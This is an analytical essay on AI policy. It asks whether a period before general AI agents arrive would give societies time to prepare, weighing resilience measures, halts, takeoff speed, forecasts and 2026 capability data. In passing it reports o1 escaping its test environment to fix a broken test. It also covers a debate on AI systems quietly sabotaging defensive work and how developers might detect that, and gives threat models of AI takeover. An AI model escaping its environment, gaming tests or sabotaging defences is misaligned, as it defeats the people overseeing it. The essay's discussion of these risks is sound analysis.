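A case from December 2026 supports them. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that work with unreleased models had uncovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to newer methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* (2026) that such surprises could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Replacing the cryptography builds resilience, but it requires updating a vast number of programs and devices, and the lead gives people time to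 do it.

Mowshowitz also expects AI to gain abilities that nobody had considered in advance. Forecasting can't lengthen the buffer in Toner's plan for these abilities. The buffer starts only when a frontier model shows the ability, so the only way to gain time is to delay the ability's spread.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for useful defences by tracing a chain from the development of an AI capability to its spread, its harmful use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Most policy for advanced AI acts on development or spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later links. The distinction matches one in climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

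One of their examples is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to a particular victim. A criminal uses AI to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into its files and sells weapon designs to a hostile state.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Harmful use | The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find |
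| Defend | Initial harm, given the use | Software flags suspicious emails, and opening the most sensitive files requires a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | Wider impact, given the initial harm | The company keeps some false documents on its servers, so a buyer can't trust the stolen designs |

Modest measures can greatly reduce losses when combined, because their effects multiply. Suppose the company expects 100 attempts a year, of which 5 percent succeed and cost it $1 million each. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 60, defence cuts the success rate to 2 percent and remedies halve the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to $600,000, even though the criminals' AI is as good as before.

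As AI changes, societies have to keep assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they help. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be permanent. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Unlike Toner, they also apply their framework to passive loss of control through overreliance on AI. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles (avoid), require human approval and audits (defend) and remove harmful AI decision-makers (remedy). The remedy works only while people still have the power to remove them.

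### Defence without a central controller

In *My techno-optimism*, the essay behind d/acc, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies reduce the harm that others do, and the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce enough of them. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, for instance, protect against pandemics without creating any obvious new threat. Buterin also strongly distrusts concentrated power, and he adds to differential development the condition that protection shouldn't depend on one powerful controller.

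Buterin's most recent essay on AI, *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), applies the same concern to the race between AI companies. It attacks "Plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep possible. Under this plan, safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can, pause when AI is about to become truly dangerous, work on making it safe and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that people on every side tend to believe they are the good ones. If several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others as a threat, which could start an arms race. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes his alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

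Public access is the hardest part to reconcile with Toner's buffer. Open models give more defenders good tools, but releasing a frontier model openly also gives attackers its capabilities on the same day. The buffer is then only as long as the advance warning people had.

### Where this differs from preparing for general agents

Both approaches favour better forecasts, stronger information security and early reporting of incidents, but they differ over where to put most of the effort. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, O.H. Scharfman grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. Scharfman thinks it is more important that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

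A measure that helps in every future may not be the best one to fund. Suppose a resilience project is worth 10 units of safety whatever happens, while an alignment project is worth 30 if general agents arrive soon and 5 if they don't. The alignment project is the better choice for anyone who thinks general agents are more than 20 percent likely to arrive soon.

Some resilience measures also depend on a particular forecast. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds in Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay: protection for democratic institutions, technical and policy groundwork for defence, measures that help regardless of how AI develops, and measures that assume AI stays under human control. The last kind could backfire if that assumption is wrong.

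Resilience works well against a novice who uses AI to make a known pathogen. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a DNA supplier that screens its orders can block access to the materials without knowing anything about the AI. A person would have to place the order in an ideal non-agentic period, whereas an agent might place it in 2026, but the screening works the same way in both cases. Disease monitoring and stockpiles of masks would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if the attack never comes.

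Defenders may still fall behind. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, propose successive layers of defence to delay, detect, withstand and combat an outbreak, but they expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because physical infrastructure can't improve as fast as software.

A misaligned general agent that its developers trust is a much harder case. Buterin considered this case in a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity. He argued that societies should do more to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and rely less on hunting down attackers, so that even a very capable AI would struggle to kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that this is preferable where feasible, but that societies have police because they can't make everyone murder-proof.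 He thinks the best protection against misaligned superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs are aligned.

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Abram Demski raised the problem of who would build the defences. In the scenario, the best AIs design them and are all on the same side, so they could quietly fail to produce any defence that would stop them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested that developers ask the AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI's list lacked a great idea, developers could treat that as evidence of sabotage and train against sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because employees who saw a gap couldn't easily tell sabotage from an ordinary difference of opinion, and their leaders might already trust the AI.

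*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a buffer could help even against takeover. If the leading closed models are aligned and the open models behind them are dangerous, the closed models can use their lead to warn people and prepare defences. This argument assumes that someone has already aligned the most capable AI, which cannot be done by building resilience.

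## The case that the period would give little protection

Sceptics dispute almost every premise behind the preparation period. Some think AI won't stay a tool for long. Others expect safety work on today's models to fail on general agents, or think there will be no period in which to do it. The most pessimistic want governments to halt the development of more capable AI.

### Why tools tend to become agents

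The idea of relying on tool AI predates modern language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in the early 2010s, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a general AI of this kind might help so much with the safety problem that earlier work on it would become irrelevant.

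The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence. The commercial argument is mostly about speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading firm needs to make each decision, even infinitely fast software could only double the firm's speed, and a rival without supervisors would be far faster. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions would usually rather already be at the destination.

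Human supervision can also stop being useful. In the early 2000s, people who chose among moves suggested by chess programs still contributed a lot to winning. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided these games.

Agency may also make a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at next often learns faster than one that has to take whatever data it gets. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails, to within 10 degrees. If they fix all their tests in advance, they need about 100. If they choose each temperature based on the last result, halving the range every time, they need seven. In favourable cases like this one, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Acting also lets a system find things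 that nobody put in its data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

Developers may even get agents without trying to build them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to solve harder problems also makes it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

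Events so far have mostly supported Gwern's argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, states the companies' motive: "capably agentic AIs are profitable AIs." *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and calls the economic incentives inexorable. Gwern is more careful, and accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

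The law can push in the other direction. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would make highly autonomous general systems riskier to sell, and companies might settle for less autonomous or less general ones. *How to Count AIs* argues that incentives can also change how the agents themselves behave, noting that even slime mould adjusts its network of tubes in response to benefits and drawbacks.

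Companies can also limit agents to the kind of bounded job Drexler describes. High-frequency trading, Gwern's own example, shows that this can be profitable. Trading programs are very autonomous, yet firms tightly restrict their actions.

Bounded designs also weaken part of the argument about intelligence. Many of Gwern's examples involve choices inside the learning process, such as which data to study or how long to think, and an AI can make these choices without having ambitions in the outside world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows a trained component to choose the tool calls, but it leaves the design of a full agent to later work. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that its Scientist AI could become agentic by accident, or because somebody deliberately modified it. These designs make it plausible that a tool can be very intelligent,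 but they do much less to show that customers will be content with one.

### A new design could undo the work

The default view also leads to another objection. If language models stay bad at unfamiliar problems, companies will have a strong incentive to find a design that learns from less data. Whoever finds one could train it immediately in data centres built for much less efficient models. If the new design were 100 times as efficient, its owner would in effect suddenly have 100 times as much computing power. A decade of slow progress could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability, which some critics think would leave humanity worse off than steady progress.

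The change could also lead companies to pursue such different designs that a safety method from one wouldn't work at another. It could make theft easier too, because more of a model's value would lie in a few secret ideas and less in huge files of weights.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, holds an extreme version of this view. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating what people tend to do in similar situations. Human brains rely more on planning and learning from reward, so people choose actions for their results. Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to work this way, and to be ruthless unless someone solves a hard technical problem first. In early 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that the niceness of Anthropic's model Claude is no evidence either way about future, more powerful AI.

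Byrnes also expects little warning. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version of this AI to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the top of that range, a team of ten would need three years. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, in which case limits on large data centres wouldn't help much. His main evidence is the brain, whose basic design is simple enough to fit in the genome but still let people invent farming, science and rockets.

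Byrnes told Liron that he expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss. If so, there would be no time for an economic transformation first.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead assumes that general AI abilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. The plan allows for some surprises if they are rare, fairly small and limited to narrow skills. If this holds, testers would have a chance to find the flaws in a safety method while AI was still too weak to do much damage.

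There is decent evidence for this assumption. A search through the history of technology found a small number of leaps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. In AI, one analysis found that researchers could predict scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold. That is still a wide margin, since a predicted score of 60 percent could turn out to be 40 or 80. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much computing power, or more.

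But smooth progress relative to these inputs can still be very fast in calendar time. By one estimate DeepMind cites, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If automation made this research ten times faster, each halving would take about 24 days. DeepMind's answer is to automate safety research too, so that much more of it gets done each day.

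All of the AI evidence comes from the current way of building AI. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if something else replaced it. They think this is unlikely because current methods have most of the money and expertise, and because companies have less reason to look elsewhere while those methods keep working. This is a problem for the default view, because people who expect a long preparation period on the grounds that language models will run into limits can't also be confident that companies will stick with them.

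In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader points out that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another sees no reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years if language models plateau, because neuroscientists have already studied the brain for so long. Other commenters reply that the alternatives may all share the same limits, and that brain-sized experiments have become cheap. A training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and might cost $30,000 in five years.

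Another reply to Byrnes is that the first version of a new design would probably use computing power inefficiently. Before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would probably have trained a weaker system on a large cluster, perhaps more than a year earlier. This seems right, since early versions of technologies are usually inefficient. But even if a year is enough time to warn people, it isn't long to redo alignment research.

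### Why there may be no gap

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak criticizes a plan in which developers build an expert AI scientist, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy general AI. He doesn't expect these steps to come one after another. AI's abilities are uneven, so it can be brilliant at one part of research and poor at the next. Industries adopt it at different speeds, and companies in many countries are developing it at once. By the time AI is a superhuman safety researcher, Barak thinks, agents will already be doing work in which mistakes could cause enormous harm. People may only realize afterwards that AGI has arrived, much as economists declare a recession after it has started.

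Barak also doubts that a single breakthrough will solve the problem. He compares AI safety to computer security, which needs many layers of protection and a lot of dull work. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI that finds security holes is of limited use to a company that cannot securely send out fixes. Even airlines, which have strong reasons to avoid crashes, took about 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100.

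In January 2025, Barak expected AGI-level technical ability within two to four years but thought the economic effects would take much longer. If he is right, general agents could arrive before the economic transformation that was supposed to fund preparations for them.

The best reply is that useful preparation doesn't require a clean gap. Barak's alternative is for developers always to devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and other protection. Suppose AI eventually does as much work as 3 million researchers, and a fifth of that work goes to safety. Two months would then yield 100,000 researcher-years of safety work. Much of it could be worthless if the AI were misaligned or nobody could check it, but the example shows that a short or blurry period could still be productive.

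Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so he thinks lessons from today's models will carry over, while Byrnes thinks they mostly won't. A sceptic therefore can't simply combine the two arguments, because the reasons for expecting no gap come from a view of gradual progress that Byrnes rejects.

### Speeding up the dangerous work too

Even a long period could give little protection if AI helped the people building dangerous agents as much as it helped safety researchers. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets.

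Speeding up capabilities and safety research equally doesn't help. Suppose, for example, that general agents require 100 units of capabilities research, and that capabilities researchers complete 10 units a year while safety researchers complete 2.

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of safety research | Years until general agents | Safety work finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 20 units |
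| 2 times | 2 times | 5 | 20 units |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 | 30 units |
| 3 times | 2 times | 3.3 | 13 units |

If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, ten years shrink to five, and safety researchers finish the same amount of work as they would have without AI. Legislators and diplomats are worse off, because they also have only five years and AI may not make them any faster. The outcome improves only if safety research speeds up more than capabilities research or somebody slows capabilities research down, as Carlsmith hopes, but commercial incentives mostly favour capabilities.

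*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a language model that only writes plans may be harmless by itself, but a dangerous agent could use those plans as soon as it arrived. A longer tool period would give the first such agent better tools. The post therefore considers whether people should speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents appear while the tools are still weak.

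This worry applies most strongly to a pure tool period followed by a sudden switch to agents. In 2025 and 2026, tools and agents have improved together, and people have seen agents fail while they were still limited. Defenders can use the planning tools too. The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that good plans help a single rogue agent more than they help everyone trying to stop it.

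Companies and governments can also change the balance deliberately. Shah and colleagues say that if AI strongly favoured capabilities research, developers might need to invest more in applying it to safety. In the example, moving researchers or computing power from capabilities to safety would both delay general agents and increase the safety work done each year.

### The case for a halt

Some people think no realistic change in the balance would be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that might last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries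 without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and Aguirre's initial cap is a thousand times that limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

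The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. This is the most controversial part, but the limits would soon fail without it. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip threshold would have to shrink to one chip within about two and a half years. A single invention can also greatly reduce the computation needed, as the transformer did by a factor of about seven.

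To catch secret projects, governments would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal, and people could keep using existing AI.

Scher and colleagues want a pause before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. Nobody can reliably predict when someone will first train such a system. The essay *The Problem* makes a similar case and adds that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which would leave little time for a late pause.

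Skeptics also distrust the alternatives. Some attacks may take few resources and be almost impossible to defend against, and even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might succeed before the defenses are ready. Skeptics also doubt that there is a level of capability at which AI can solve alignment and is still safe to use.

During the halt, researchers would try to build a strong alignment field with a several-year record of solving problems, and to agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would strengthen controls on misuse and set up one cautious development project under global monitoring. They might also want to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think a pause of around five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would therefore prepare for a long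 halt and end it early if alignment proved easier than expected.

They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as in earlier arms control. Critics also worry that a government could abuse its power to track chips and question researchers. Supporters reply that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That concern is serious, but the inspection powers could still be abused.

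A halt would itself create a long preparation period, because people could go on using existing AI, which would stay roughly as capable as it was when the halt began. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in when to stop and how much more capable AI should become first.

### Which objections would defeat the strategy

If a small team could go from an obscure prototype to superintelligence within a few months, most preparation would be useless, with the main exception of alignment research aimed at the new kind of AI. The strategy would also fail if AI always sped up dangerous research more than safety research, because a more productive period would then make matters worse. It is doubtful that AI would always have this effect, since companies and governments can move resources and restrict some research.

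The pressure to build agents is much less damaging. It rules out plans that depend on AI having no goals, but people can still prepare for general agents while using the more limited agents of 2026. A slower change of design would make many alignment methods obsolete, but repaired software, working inspection systems and better-staffed regulators would remain. If there is no clear gap before general agents arrive, developers have to start the safety work now and continue it as AI improves.

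The case for a halt depends on how hard alignment is. If solving alignment takes decades, a preparation period of a few years can't be enough on its own. Governments could still use those years to learn how to track chips and verify an agreement, which a longer halt would require.

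## Whether such a period exists and how long it could last

How much a few years of warning helps depends on how long people need to act on it. The usable time for a preparation is the length of the preparation period minus the delay before the preparation takes effect. If the period lasts 36 months and a government needs 24 months to pass an inspection law and train inspectors, the inspectors have 12 months on the job before general agents arrive. If the period lasts only 24 months, the usable time is zero.

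The same cut, from 36 months to 24, does much less harm to quick preparations. A company that needs 3 months to install a tool for repairing security holes would have 21 months of protection instead of 33. A short period does the most harm to slow preparations such as treaties, regulators and new infrastructure, and starting them late does just as much harm. AI was already finding security holes and helping with safety research in 2026, so part of any preparation period has probably passed.

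### Unfamiliar problems

People who expect a long period by default think AI will gain learned skills much faster than fluid intelligence. A set of abstract, turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3 tests this fairly directly. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it (Chollet, 2026). The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so remembering a lot of text should help little.

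People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, the models understood what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

This gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in a second one. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Most of Astra's remaining difficulty therefore seems to have been with memory.

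A system could in principle solve such games by trying everything, so ARC Prize also counts moves. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand. When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and patrols that moved.

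Some of this may be crystallized skill. Developers can generate endless practice games, just as they can mathematics problems, and a model that has played enough of them may find new games more familiar than they look. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

AI does less well on other tests. In July, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*), even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general ranking in November 2026.

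There is strong evidence that current methods can produce systems that work out unfamiliar problems, at least in small, closed worlds. The evidence that those systems could learn an unfamiliar job in a messy office is much weaker. But anyone who predicted a long non-agentic period because AI was failing ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 should now expect a shorter one.

### The pace of progress

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year.

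OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 at the start of the faster trend, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 174. A line starting at o1-mini and rising 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months ahead of it. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, but evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests a speed-up.

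Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found after eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

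If the length of the period depended only on this pace, the government in the example would be in trouble:

| Pace compared with before | Length of the period | Usable time after a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 36 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 times | About 28 months | About 4 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | None (inspectors are 6 months late) |
| 3 times | 12 months | None (inspectors are 12 months late) |

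The estimate is shaky, however. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping rival developers, but it means outsiders can't easily check either explanation.

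Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on this, on the oversight of agents and on the use of computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation.

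By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The ratings deserve some suspicion because the company used its own product to rate that product. The 26 percent figure also doesn't mean that research is 26 percent faster, because the remaining work may limit the overall pace. But the rise is too steep to be explained by even a large, constant bias in the ratings.

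Tests may also stop giving warning when it is most needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on long tasks, close to the limit of what METR could then measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A government that waits for a clear test result before starting a two-year project may therefore start too late.

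### Economic effects so far

Programming should be one of the first fields where AI has large economic effects, because companies already sell capable coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes don't seem to have been worthless.

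Still, this was one firm, and its managers had told people to produce more. A developer under such pressure can split one large change into two small ones. The number of pull requests is also weak evidence of whether customers got better software.

Another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in September.

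Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes a third of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes about 12 percent of the original total time, while design, review and testing still take 67 percent. The release takes 79 percent as long as before, so the team can make about 27 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only 50 percent more.

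These gains would barely show in national growth figures. If software development made up 2 percent of an economy's costs, and AI let it produce 30 percent more for the same money, total output would rise by about 0.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which normal fluctuations in growth could easily hide. Employment could rise or fall, since a firm whose programmers become more productive can dismiss some of them or build more software.

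Revenue is growing much faster. One would normally expect growth to slow as products mature, but it accelerated in 2026, which Epoch AI calls "simply astonishing". One possible explanation it gives is a temporary boost from coding agents becoming good enough for many customers around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If that is right, agents are driving the early economic boom, which was expected to come before agents.

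AI is growing fast, but from too small a base to be transformative yet. Suppose customers pay AI companies $100 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, which is a third of a percent. If that share tripled every year, it would reach 9 percent after three years. So a transformation could be close, even though in programming, the most promising case, AI has so far produced far more activity than finished products.

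### Whether general agents could come first

The strategy needs the economy to change before general agents arrive, but agents could easily come first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra discusses Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. For example, a travel-booking agent has to fail with real bookings before its makers can learn from the failures. Collecting this experience takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

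This is a good reason to expect slow change in many industries. It applies less to AI research, where an agent can run experiments on a company's computers without waiting for customers. AI could take over research inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and building firms still work much as they did before. Boaz Barak similarly expects AI's technical ability to advance faster than its economic effects.

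The limit might also delay general agents. If an AI system needs thousands of real examples to learn each new job, it will have to learn from work across the economy before it can become general. Economic transformation would then come before general agents, as the strategy requires. That order is no longer assured if a system can learn a job from a manual and a few days' practice. Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games makes such fast learning more plausible, but the poor results on Epoch AI's staff tasks suggest that AI systems can't yet learn jobs this way.

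If general agents came first, preparation would have to rely on the AI labour available inside the leading companies, and legislators would have little experience of AI in ordinary life.

### Forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in June. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) said 2047.

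The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

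Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also said on a podcast that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasters are predicting different things. AI doesn't have to beat good professionals in every occupation before it can take over, so Christiano could be right about the danger even if the panel's milestone is years away. But the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is similar to the panel's, so the gap of about two decades between those forecasts is a real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

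The date of the survey also matters, because the panel answered when leading systems still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and months before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues say that report influenced them more than any other evidence. Before the report, even their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress by November as much as they now think it has.

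They responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures that fit METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Simpler methods give later dates. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. All of these methods rely on one or two years of data, mostly from one company. The model also deserves less trust about the next major development because it had just failed to predict the most important one of the year, although its error was to predict too little progress.

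The panel is broader and less likely to consist of people who already feared rapid progress, but its answers are old by 2026 standards. A reasonable estimate would put the median between those of the two groups, with a wide range around it. A 24-month project that starts in December 2026 would finish more than 18 years early if the panel's median is right, but about a year late or worse if the other group is right and AI can do all white-collar work before 2028.

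### Buying time on purpose

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the training of its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

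Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it does very little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

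The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research and so leads to better AI. Nobody knows the right assumptions for such a model, so the group uses a wide range and reports the median result. The delay is short mainly because only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, stops, while researchers continue to improve their methods with existing models.

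As a rough illustration, suppose the new model would make research 5 percent faster than the current one. Getting it 42 days late would set research back by 5 percent of 42 days' progress, or about 2 days. This calculation leaves out much of what the group's model includes, such as the way one improvement speeds up the next.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. These waits should achieve more because they recur with every model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

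| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
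| 60–90-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
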